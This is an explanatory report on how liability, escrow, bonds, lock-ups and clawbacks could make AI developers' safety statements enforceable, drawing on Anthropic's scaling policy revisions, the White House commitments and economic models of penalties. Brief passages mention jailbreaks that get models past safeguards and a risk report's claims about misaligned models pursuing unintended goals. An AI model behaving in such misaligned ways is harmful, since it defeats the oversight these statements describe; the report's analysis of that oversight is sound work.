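# Making AI developers' published safety statements enforceable: liability, escrow, bonds, lock-ups and clawbacks

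## What AI developers state about safety, and what makes a statement enforceable

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish a great deal about the dangers of those models and their own precautions. Some of this appears in safety frameworks, which describe how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. With most new models, developers also publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, capabilities and safeguards. They make further claims in blog posts, executives' essays, marketing and, since 2026, the prospectuses that companies issue when they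 offer shares to the public. All of these contain safety statements, meaning published claims by a developer about the risks of its models or how it manages them.

Customers, investors, officials and job applicants act on AI developers' published safety statements, but hardly any of them can check whether a statement is true. A developer that exaggerates its precautions may earn as much trust as one that describes them honestly, while spending less on safety. Enforcement removes that advantage by making false safety statements expensive. How well this can work depends a good deal on the kind of statement the developer made.

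### Five kinds of safety statement

Some safety statements report facts. When it announced the third version of its framework on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is Anthropic's name for a set of protections against theft of a model and against its misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The company's internal records should show whether it activated them that month. Lawyers call a statement of past or present fact on which others may rely a representation. System cards contain many of these, such as statements that the developer ran a particular test or that the model got a particular score. Representations can be quite narrow, though, and a statement that safeguards were activated does not claim that they work.

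Safety frameworks mostly describe processes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, describes how the company produces its periodic Risk Reports. In-house experts write a draft, separate internal reviewers look for gaps, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Such a description is accurate only while the company follows that process, so anyone challenging it needs evidence of how the company routinely works, such as minutes, e-mails and staff testimony.

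In the same document, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. A promise is neither true nor false when a company makes it, but a deadline at least lets outsiders see later whether the company kept it.

Opinions are harder to enforce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. A Risk Report's conclusion that the overall risk is low, or that the benefits justify it, is also an opinion. A legal challenger usually has to show that the speaker did not hold the opinion, or that it implied a factual basis that did not exist, rather than just that it was wrong.

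Predictions are even harder to challenge. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard for preventing misuse by people with basic technical training, but immediately adds that it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. If an attacker succeeds next year, the prediction will have been wrong without anyone having lied.

Real documents mix all of these kinds of statement, sometimes within a few lines. Anthropic keeps a public list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It headed one goal, set on 19 February 2026, "World-class internal red-teaming" (red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). "World-class" is puffery, praise too vague for a court to treat as a factual claim. Below the heading, Anthropic set a much more definite target. By 1 January 2027 it would have an internal method for finding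 jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. It also predicted, with "moderate confidence", that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons safeguards between 20 April and 11 September. That report is a representation, and somebody with access to the two sets of findings could test it, but so far Anthropic has set the goal, run the comparison and judged the result itself.

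### What a claimant has to show

Suppose a developer states in a system card that outside biologists tested its new model, when no such test took place. This is a clear false representation, but that alone does not mean anyone can make the developer pay.

The developer must have owed somebody a legal duty. Posting a document on a website does not normally create a contract with its readers, so the duty has to come from somewhere else. It may come from a statute such as California's SB 53, which prohibits certain false safety statements, or from the general law of fraud and deception. It may also come from a contract in which the developer gives a warranty, a contractual assurance that a fact is true, which gives the other party a claim if it is not. (Developers' terms of use for customers may well disclaim warranties.)

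The duty must also protect the claimant. A hospital that bought access to the model under a contract with such a warranty can sue on it, but its patients generally cannot. Often only public authorities can enforce deception statutes, and the rules on false prospectuses protect people who bought the shares. A family harmed in an attack planned with the model's help might sue for negligence, but that claim would concern the developer's conduct, and a system card the family never read would have little bearing on it.

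Someone must then prove that the statement was false. The developer holds the contracts, invoices and logs that would show the test was invented. Provability is the probability that someone proves to whoever decides the case that a false safety statement is false. It is fairly high for a test that never happened, at least once a court orders the developer to hand over its files, and far lower for a statement like "our safeguards are robust". Where provability is close to zero, even an enormous penalty deters very little.

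Many claims require the claimant to prove more than that a statement was false. A false statement is material if it matters to the decision of the person who relied on it. A report of a biosecurity test that never took place would probably be material, but a slightly wrong count of test questions probably would not. Reliance means that the claimant acted on the statement. Fault concerns the developer's state of mind. To prove fraud, a claimant must typically show that the developer knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, but a developer can breach a warranty even if everyone in the company sincerely believed the statement.

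Finally, the law has to offer a remedy, such as damages, a civil penalty or an order to correct the statement. Damages achieve little against a defendant that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay them, and almost any company could be judgment-proof after a catastrophe.

Businesses in other industries have devices for filling some of these gaps, mostly by settling in advance who pays and when:

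- Escrow is money or shares that a neutral party holds and then releases or forfeits under agreed conditions.
- A performance bond is a guarantee by a third party, the surety, to pay a fixed sum if someone does not meet an obligation.
- A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares until a set date or event.
- A clawback is the recovery of pay or shares that a company has already awarded.
- Joint and several liability is a rule under which a claimant can make any one of several defendants pay the whole loss.

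Securities law already imposes joint liability if a prospectus is false, and this applies to Anthropic's. Escrow, bonds, lock-ups and clawbacks are ordinary commercial tools, but tying them to the truth of AI safety statements is for now largely a proposal. Each needs a trigger, the event or finding that causes someone to forfeit the money or shares, which again raises the problem of proof.

### The White House commitments

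The AI industry's first large set of safety promises had none of these means of enforcement. In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on capabilities and safety, research societal risks, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges.

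Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether the companies had done these things. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the White House text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, contained sufficient evidence. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored every item, and the whole team settled disagreements.

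The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (Wang and colleagues give the average on this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results; their company-by-company description fits the lower figure.) The highest average was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but it overstates how well the industry did, because half of the companies made no models that generate either and most of those received the points by default.

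A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so 53% does not mean that the companies broke about half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well and, for good security reasons, say nothing about it publicly. The scoring could also be generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

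The rate of disagreement is more relevant to enforcement. The two scorers differed on 117 of the 480 judgements, about one in four, and the researchers name ambiguous wording as a core reason. For example, the companies had committed themselves "generally" to "empowering trust and safety teams". If two careful readers with the same rubric cannot agree on whether a company has done that, a judge would struggle too. The commitments were also unlikely to reach a judge, because they carried no penalties and nobody had the job of monitoring them. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise wording, commitments tailored to what each company does, and published progress reports, for instance after six months. Those changes would make it much easier to show that a company had broken a commitment, but would not by themselves give anyone the right to sue it.

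### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was much more precise. It paired levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards required at each. If a model still in training proved as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, and that security was not yet in place, Anthropic would "pause training" until it was. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

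Two less prominent passages qualified this. The board could approve policy changes proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting an external body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company had to publish the new text before it took effect. In a footnote, Anthropic also reserved the option of lowering its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

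In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The goals in its Roadmap are "not hard commitments". In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. The ASL-3 protections stayed in place.

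Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers set the pace if one careful developer stops while the others carry on. It gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but the science of testing models could not show clearly whether they had crossed them. US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND, for example, judges the highest security level in its own scheme "currently not possible".

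Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's systems lacked the dangerous capabilities, because finding the opposite would have obliged the company to stop or slow down, at great cost. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. If he is right, attaching a heavy consequence to a company's own finding gives it a reason to get the finding wrong. The same would hold for an escrow or a lock-up triggered by the developer's own risk assessment.

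Plenty of people were angry. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI developers' safety commitments worthless. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that readers easily got the impression of a binding commitment to pause and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

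Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably than they had at first. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a commitment it would not keep. But they worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies will weaken their own frameworks, and that Anthropic still assesses itself. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits a lot of important information, and people within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions are met.

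Changing a promise is different from making a false statement of fact. In May 2025 Anthropic stated what it would do under certain conditions. It withdrew that statement in February 2026, by its own account before it had reached the higher levels at which keeping the promise would have become burdensome. The withdrawal did not make the 2025 statement false. The statement would have been false from the start if Anthropic had never intended to pause, because the law can treat an insincere promise as a misrepresentation of the speaker's intentions. Proving insincerity would take internal evidence, and outside observers' doubts are not evidence of it.

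The reported conversations with employees are legally more interesting because "this policy binds us" is a claim about the policy as it stands, whereas "We plan to pause" is a promise. The revision clause and the footnote are both evidence against that claim. A person who took a job at Anthropic because of such an assurance could at least point to a representation. They would still have to prove what the employee said, that it mattered to their decision, and that they suffered a loss. They would also have to explain why they did not read the published text.

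A company can normally change a contractual promise only if the other party agrees or the contract allows it, but it can change its own policy whenever its board agrees. Anthropic changes its policy often, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. Anyone who wants to hold the company to a sentence in the policy first has to establish which version was in force at the time.

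Nine months after it gave up the commitment to pause, Anthropic voluntarily paused some of its work. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's stock market debut, Amodei announced that it had halted the general release of new advanced models and had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no safety or security incident lay behind the delay, and the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. In the same essay, Amodei writes that the company would stop if it ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely. This is also a promise to pause, but it depends on a belief held inside Anthropic, and an outsider would find it very hard to prove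 that the belief had changed.

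## How much money must be at stake for a safety statement to be believed

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in safe AI costs the company nothing, and a less sincere company could publish the same sentence. A statement is easier to believe if an insincere company could not afford to copy it. Fines, damages, escrow, bonds and clawbacks can all have that effect, because each puts money at risk if the statement is false. The sum must be large enough that liars won't treat it as a cost of doing business, but not so large that honest developers keep quiet.

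### The range that works

In the earlier system card example, a developer states that outside biologists tested its new model. The statement is worth b to the developer, perhaps in extra sales or a higher share price. If the statement is false, someone proves it false with probability p (the provability of the falsehood). If it is true, a court or arbitrator may still wrongly find it false, with probability q, because records are missing or experts disagree. Either finding costs the developer a sum L.

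A developer that skipped the test but claims otherwise gains b and loses pL on average. Lying stops paying once pL is greater than b, so L must be greater than b/p. A developer that really arranged the test also gains b, and loses qL on average. It will publish the statement only if qL is less than b, so L must be less than b/q. Together, these conditions give:

b/p < L < b/q

When the stake is within this range, only developers whose statement is true gain by making it, so readers can believe the statement without trusting the developer's character. If the stake is smaller, liars publish the statement too, and if it is larger, even honest developers stay silent. The range exists only if p is greater than q, meaning that false statements fail more often than true ones.

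The amount that must be at stake, L, depends heavily on the evidence. As an illustration, suppose a statement is worth $500 million to the developer, and that a liar has a 20% chance of losing L (p = 0.2) while an honest developer has a 2% chance (q = 0.02). L must then be between $2.5 billion and $25 billion, which leaves plenty of room for error. At $5 billion, a liar loses $1 billion on average to gain $500 million, while an honest developer loses $100 million on average and still comes out $400 million ahead.

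If the statement is harder to check, so that p falls to 0.05 and q rises to 0.04, the minimum rises to $10 billion and the maximum falls to $12.5 billion. At $11 billion, an honest developer can expect to lose $440 million of its $500 million gain, and a slightly cautious board would rather not make the statement. If q is actually 0.05, one percentage point higher, no sum works.

A smaller sum may be enough if the developer can cheaply make the statement true. Suppose the biologists charge $50 million. Hiring them lowers the developer's chance of forfeiting L from p to q, so the developer will hire them rather than lie if (p − q)L exceeds their fee. This requires L to exceed about $280 million in the easier example and $5 billion in the harder one. A developer that cannot make the statement true at any price will lie unless L exceeds b/p.

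All this assumes that developers care only about average gains and losses, and that p stays the same as L grows. But p may fall, because a company facing a loss of $10 billion will spend far more on lawyers than one facing a loss of $10 million, and a judge may want stronger proof before imposing the larger loss.

### Warranties and hostages

Economists worked out much of this for ordinary goods. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) distinguishes statements that are easy to check after a sale from those that are not. A diamond's weight is easy to check, so the seller can guarantee it directly by promising to take the diamond back if an objective party finds that it weighs less than stated. The quality of a car's construction is much harder to describe or verify, but anyone can tell when the car breaks down. Since badly made cars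 break down more often, a warranty against breakdowns can substitute for a guarantee of quality.

AI developers could use both methods. A developer could guarantee that outside biologists ran a particular test, which an auditor could check against contracts and reports. "Our safeguards are robust" is more like a claim that a car is well made. To back it, the developer could agree to forfeit money if an independent panel gets detailed weapons instructions out of the model within a year. This would raise p, because it is easier to demonstrate a successful jailbreak than to prove that safeguards are weak in general. It would also raise q, because determined attackers sometimes defeat good safeguards. In Grossman's model, the probability of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas the probability of a jailbreak also depends on how many people try and how skilled they are.

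Warranties can also help buyers compare sellers. Grossman contrasts his model, which has a single seller, with an earlier one by the economist Michael Spence, in which many sellers compete. In Spence's model, sellers with better products offer larger warranties, which they can afford because they pay out less often. Likewise, b/p and b/q differ because the same L costs a liar more on average than it costs an honest developer.

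*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examines how businesses use "hostages" to support exchange. A hostage is something valuable that one party puts at risk in advance and loses if it lets the other down. Shares in escrow could serve as a hostage for a safety statement. They would discourage the developer from lying and could compensate the people it misled. Offering them would also show that the developer expects to get them back. Because the escrow agent would already hold the shares, compensation would not depend on whether the developer could pay later.

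Both p and q depend on who receives the hostage if the developer forfeits it. A customer who would receive $5 billion of shares has a strong incentive to allege that a true statement is false, which raises q. Giving the shares to a charity instead would remove that incentive, but it would also give the customer less reason to investigate a suspicious statement, which would lower p.

### Developers that cannot pay

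A developer cannot lose more than it has, a limit that the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. As Bauer (2026) summarises the result in *Three Ceilings*, when a company's assets fall short of the harm, its liability is effectively limited to the capital that claimants can reach, whatever a court awards. In the harder example above, L had to be at least $10 billion. If claimants can reach only $5 billion, lying costs the developer $250 million on average and still leaves it $250 million better off.

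The problem is much worse when a company is liable for harm from the model itself. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Basic safeguards cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk of catastrophe, while advanced ones cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% risk. The advanced safeguards cost $40 million more but prevent an average of $1 billion of harm. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for harm however careful it was, but it can never lose more than its $5 billion. The advanced safeguards therefore save it an average of only $25 million, so it has no financial reason to buy them. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which a developer with better safeguards has some chance of escaping liability altogether. That chance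 gives even a company that could not pay the full damages a reason to take more care.

But he does not think a negligence rule solves the problem. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, had already argued that liability cannot give a company enough financial reason to avoid harms larger than its resources, and that courts should therefore complement regulation rather than replace it.

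Liability for false statements has two advantages over liability for harm. First, before any catastrophe happens, while the developer still has money to pay, someone may be able to show that a test never took place. Second, the necessary L depends on what the lie was worth to the developer and how likely it was to be discovered, rather than on the damage a catastrophe would do. Ten billion dollars is a large sum, but it is a twentieth of the damage in Ramakrishnan's example.

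Large claims can also lead developers to take bigger risks. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer awaiting a ruinous judgment may do so in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little more to lose. The same could happen if a developer had pledged most of its value on a safety statement and then learned that investigators were about to show it was false.

### How large a pledge courts will enforce

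Even a rich developer cannot always pledge as much as it likes, because courts may refuse to enforce an agreed payment far above the actual loss. Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy in Tallinn, built this limit into a series of 2026 working papers on professionals who use AI to produce work such as audits, legal advice and software. A client cannot easily tell whether such a professional could still catch the AI's mistakes, but one who could might prove it by promising to pay if the work fails. Readers of safety statements have a similar problem, although Bauer's models deal with individual jobs for paying clients.

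He sets three conditions on L, the amount the professional pledges to pay for a proven failure. Let v be the value of a job, which the client loses if the work fails, and let θ (theta) be the probability that the client can prove a failure when one occurs. The pledge then pays the client θL per failure on average. To compensate the client in full, θL must be at least v, so L must be at least v/θ. The professional must also be able to pay, so L cannot exceed the capital that the client can reach. Finally, L cannot exceed mv, where m is the largest multiple of the client's loss that a court will enforce.

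Because L must be at least v/θ and at most mv, the pledge is feasible only if m is at least 1/θ. If clients can prove four out of five failures, m must be at least 1.25. If they can prove only one in five, it must be at least 5. These minimums don't depend on how much the job is worth. Bauer estimates m at about 1 in the United States, where courts compare the agreed payment with the expected or actual loss, and between 1.2 and 4 in England. When m is 1, the pledge fully compensates clients only if they can prove every failure.

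The remaining condition depends on the job's size. Suppose a professional has $30 million that clients can reach and m is 3. For jobs worth less than $10 million, the courts' limit is tighter than the professional's capital, so more insurance would not help. For larger jobs, the capital is the tighter limit, so changing the law would not help.

For AI developers based in the United States, this is a serious obstacle. If a developer agreed to pay a customer five times the customer's loss for a false safety statement, a court would probably not enforce the agreement, on Bauer's reading of American law. Large multiples would have to come from a statute, or from a contract that does not treat the payment as a penalty for breach.

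Bauer's v/θ looks like b/p, but he calls the resemblance "formal only". His formula compensates a client for an AI failure that nobody chose. The inequality for safety statements is meant to deter a deliberate lie, and the liar's gain can be quite different from the victim's loss. His three conditions also contain nothing like q, so they set no limit on how much an honest provider will agree to risk.

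One of Bauer's cautions does apply to safety statements. He cites the legal scholar Richard Craswell, who showed that dividing by a single average probability of punishment can give the wrong amount when the probability varies from case to case. Bauer worries about reviewers who miss a professional's errors because they use the same underlying AI model. A developer making safety statements can choose its lies, and will tend to choose those that outsiders are least able to expose. The relevant p is therefore the provability of those lies, which may be well below the average.

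A low legal limit on pledges can also hide differences among good providers. In Bauer (2026), *How Contract Law Bounds Liability Signaling of Human Fallback Capability*, the best providers may all pledge the legal maximum. Clients then know that these providers are good but cannot tell which is best.

### Can the legal limit depend on itself?

So far m has been a fixed number. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) considers what would happen if m depended on how well pledges work. English courts now ask whether a payment is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest, which can be wider than its financial loss. Bauer supposes that a client could have a legitimate interest in the professional's continued ability to catch the AI's mistakes.

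His model makes four assumptions. First, every contract sets the payment at the highest multiple that courts would ever allow. Second, if a court recognises the client's interest, it enforces the full payment, and otherwise it enforces only the actual loss. Third, the court recognises that interest only if a pledge of that type would work at the multiple that people currently expect courts to enforce. Fourth, cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure, so some pledges work at lower multiples than others.

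If people expect courts to enforce a multiple m of the loss, and F(m) is the share of cases in which a pledge then works, the average multiple that courts go on to enforce is 1 + λF(m), where λ (lambda) is the highest allowed multiple minus 1. In Bauer's calibration for England, λ is 3, so the highest multiple is 4. If people expect a multiple of 2, enough pledges work to bring the average to about 2.4. Expectations then rise, more pledges work, and the multiple climbs to 4. If people expect 1.5, hardly any pledges work, the average is about 1.03, and expectations fall to 1.

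A fixed point is a multiple that courts will enforce on average if people expect it. Bauer finds that 1 is always a fixed point, because a pledge limited to the actual loss cannot make up for imperfect proof, so no pledge works and no court sees an interest to protect. England also has a stable fixed point at 4, with a tipping point between the two at 1.77. The United States has only the fixed point at 1, since Bauer assumes American law protects no interest beyond compensation. In England, he finds, if insurers withdrew for long enough and the capital behind pledges fell below 1.77 times the value of the jobs, the multiple could drop to 1 and stay there even after the insurers returned.

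The model is ingenious, but there is little evidence that courts behave as it assumes. Bauer knows of no judgment that has recognised the interest he describes, and accepts that a single ruling against it could refute the model for that country. He took the English maximum from one series of rulings on a default interest rate. The model's results also depend heavily on the assumption that contracts always use the highest multiple. If courts instead enforced only the multiple people expected, the tipping point would disappear and the multiple would generally drift down to 1. Bauer had software check some of the proofs, but that does not make the assumptions more realistic. The simpler condition that m must be at least 1/θ does not depend on these assumptions.

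### Saying less and testing less

A developer could also avoid making a precise statement and write that it "takes biological risks very seriously and works with leading experts". Suppose this vague sentence is worth $300 million, compared with $500 million for the statement about outside biologists, and that nobody could ever prove it false. In the harder example, with L at $11 billion, an honest developer nets an average of $60 million from the precise statement and $300 million from the vague one. Honest developers and liars will therefore both choose the vague statement, and readers can no longer tell them apart.

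A penalty of $11 billion is too high here because it was calculated by counting the whole $500 million as the gain from being precise. The gain, b, is the $200 million that a precise statement earns over the best safe alternative, so the penalty, L, has to be between $4 billion and $5 billion. Honest developers would then choose the precise statement, but their average advantage from doing so would be at most $40 million. If readers treat vague statements more generously, a smaller penalty will drive honest developers to make vague statements.

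Grossman argues that readers should give vague or missing statements no benefit of the doubt. He imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples, who may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If the seller says a box holds "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller states the exact number. On this reasoning, readers should give a developer no credit for biosecurity tests it does not mention, so a developer that ran some has good reason to say so.

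This works for apples because counting them costs almost nothing and buyers know that the seller has counted. Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities may be expensive, and readers may not know whether the developer has done it. A developer may stay silent because its results were bad, because the details would help an attacker, or because it never ran the test. If readers cannot tell these reasons apart, they cannot assume that every silent developer got the worst results. The last reason is especially troublesome because a developer can always choose not to run the test.

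Ramakrishnan argues that liability encourages developers to avoid learning about their products' dangers. Companies with dangerous products already have commercial reasons to do this, since bad results can harm their reputation, and the threat of lawsuits gives them more. A safety test that finds a problem may help a victim show that the product caused the harm. It may also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages (meant to punish rather than compensate). He points to litigation over toxic substances, where legal scholars have described the same incentives. He thinks the effect could be stronger in AI, because makers of many other dangerous products face regulators who can penalise them for not testing, while AI developers have no comparable regulator.

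Liability can distort how a company releases a model as well as how it tests it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If it publishes the weights instead, victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a legal reason to prefer the riskier form of release. Under a negligence rule, the developer would have to weigh that advantage against the chance that a court would find the release itself careless.

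He finds this particularly worrying because so much of the expertise on AI risk is inside the companies, and hardly anyone else can take over if they stop looking. His argument is about incentives and does not establish how many tests developers have actually avoided. Pressure can also come from sources other than lawsuits. Karnofsky described strong pressure within Anthropic, created by the company's own policy, to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities.

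Ramakrishnan's argument concerns liability for harm, and liability for false statements can work differently. A developer that runs a test, finds a problem and publishes an accurate account has not made a false statement. The danger comes when it has already made a reassuring statement that a new test might contradict. Much then depends on the kind of legal claim it faces. Ignorance can be a defence to fraud but not to breach of warranty, so a developer has good reason to run the test before it gives a warranty. But if it would have to pay for honest mistakes, it may decide not to give one.

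### Protecting disclosure

The most direct response is to make publication compulsory. In Grossman's model, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying, because sellers already reveal everything they know. The less his assumptions hold in practice, the more such a law can achieve. If a developer must state whether it tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and who ran the test, it can no longer use vague wording to hide that there was no test. It has to admit this, lie, or arrange a test.

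Compulsory publication only covers what the law asks for. If the law asks for a general description of the developer's approach to risk, lawyers will write one that nobody could prove false. Executives also remain free to say less in interviews, blog posts and other voluntary statements, where a frank remark about danger may carry a legal risk that silence does not. A duty to publish test results does not by itself require developers to run more tests.

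Good-faith defences, such as the one in SB 53, protect developers that made an honest mistake. They are meant to lower q, but they usually lower p as well, because liars can also claim to have acted in good faith. In the easier example, L could be anywhere from $2.5 billion to $25 billion. If a good-faith defence cuts q from 0.02 to 0.005 and p only from 0.2 to 0.15, the range becomes $3.3 billion to $100 billion, and honest developers can speak with much less worry. If it cuts p to 0.05 and leaves q at 0.02, the range shrinks to between $10 billion and $25 billion, and the defence has mainly helped liars. A defence based purely on sincere belief also rewards developers for not checking whether their statements are true. Requiring reasonable grounds for the belief would give them a reason to test and keep records.

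Reduced penalties for self-reporting can give a developer a reason to come forward if it discovers, after publication, that one of its statements is false. Suppose L is $5 billion and a developer that reports itself pays only 10% of it, or $500 million. If p, the chance that someone else proves the falsehood, is 20%, silence costs an average of $1 billion, so the developer does better to report. If p is 5%, silence costs an average of only $250 million, so the developer will keep quiet. The reduced share therefore has to be smaller than p. But a large discount could encourage developers to lie, benefit for a while and then confess, unless they also had to give up what they had gained. A regulator can reduce its own fine, but unless the law provides otherwise, customers and shareholders could still use the confession in their own lawsuits.

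Ramakrishnan suggests adding penalties instead. A developer that lost a lawsuit over harm from its model would owe extra damages if it had failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or if it had not employed competent independent experts to look for risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, directors and executives could be personally liable for that failure. These measures would make ignorance more expensive, but they would apply only after a victim had won in court, which is less likely when the developer has avoided collecting evidence. Extra damages also do little to deter a company that the ordinary damages would already bankrupt.

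Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any such change to liability could adequately counteract the incentive not to look. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce their models' risks, and should empower government officials or independent private firms to check that they do so competently before anyone is harmed. Such checks would also help with false statements, because they would generate evidence that the developer could not suppress by avoiding tests. Competent checkers would both raise p and lower q.

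## How the truth of a safety statement can be checked

A competent checker can test some kinds of claims more easily than others. A developer's files can show that a biosecurity test never took place, but they will not settle whether its model poses a low risk. Claims that a safeguard was active, that staff followed a process, or that a model lacks a dangerous capability fall between these two, roughly in order of increasing difficulty.

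### Five claims, from easiest to hardest

If outsiders ran a test, they hold copies of the records that the developer cannot secretly change. An adjudicator who had the paperwork, the model's answers and the scores could decide whether the test happened, which version of the model the testers used, and whether the published score is right.

Establishing that the result means what readers think it means is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports Anthropic's warning that scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. A developer could run a test ten ways and publish only the most favorable score without saying anything false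 in its system card. To catch this, a checker needs the log of every run, including the unpublished ones.

The evidence that a safeguard was active is in server logs, configuration files and software histories, nearly all of which the developer holds. The main difficulty is coverage, because a filter might run on the public chatbot but not on the version employees use, or it might have been off for a weekend. An adjudicator could decide whether it ran on a particular service during particular hours. Testers can check whether it worked by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it stops.

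Checking claims about process depends on internal records and witnesses, and some industries require much better records than AI developers keep. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an aviation standard that requires manufacturers to document software throughout its life, so that regulators can trace and audit their work. The paper also describes how formal compliance can hide a hollow process, as in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An adjudicator can usually decide whether a review meeting took place and who approved the result, but needs candid witnesses to decide whether the reviewers had the relevant evidence and were free to object.

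A claim that a model lacks a capability is harder to check because the evidence consists of failed attempts to elicit that capability, and is only as good as the effort behind them. A single success refutes the claim, and anyone with access to the model might achieve one, perhaps months later with a better technique. That would show that the developer was wrong, but not that it lied. An adjudicator could more easily decide whether the developer's testers used the best methods available at the time and really found nothing.

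The hardest claim to check is that risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, into eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that, if it exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Disproving the second would not disprove the first. It is also unclear what would disprove either, since a "somewhat likely" outcome can fail to happen even if the odds were judged correctly. A further claim is that Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, but no experiment can show that Anthropic has overlooked nothing.

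Outside experts can still examine the reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on the risk of models automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published a second version of its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. A reviewer can therefore get a company to correct weak points, but the result is another expert opinion. An adjudicator would do better to ask whether the facts behind the developer's conclusion were true, whether the developer left out contrary evidence, and whether its executives believed what they published.

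### What a clean test record proves

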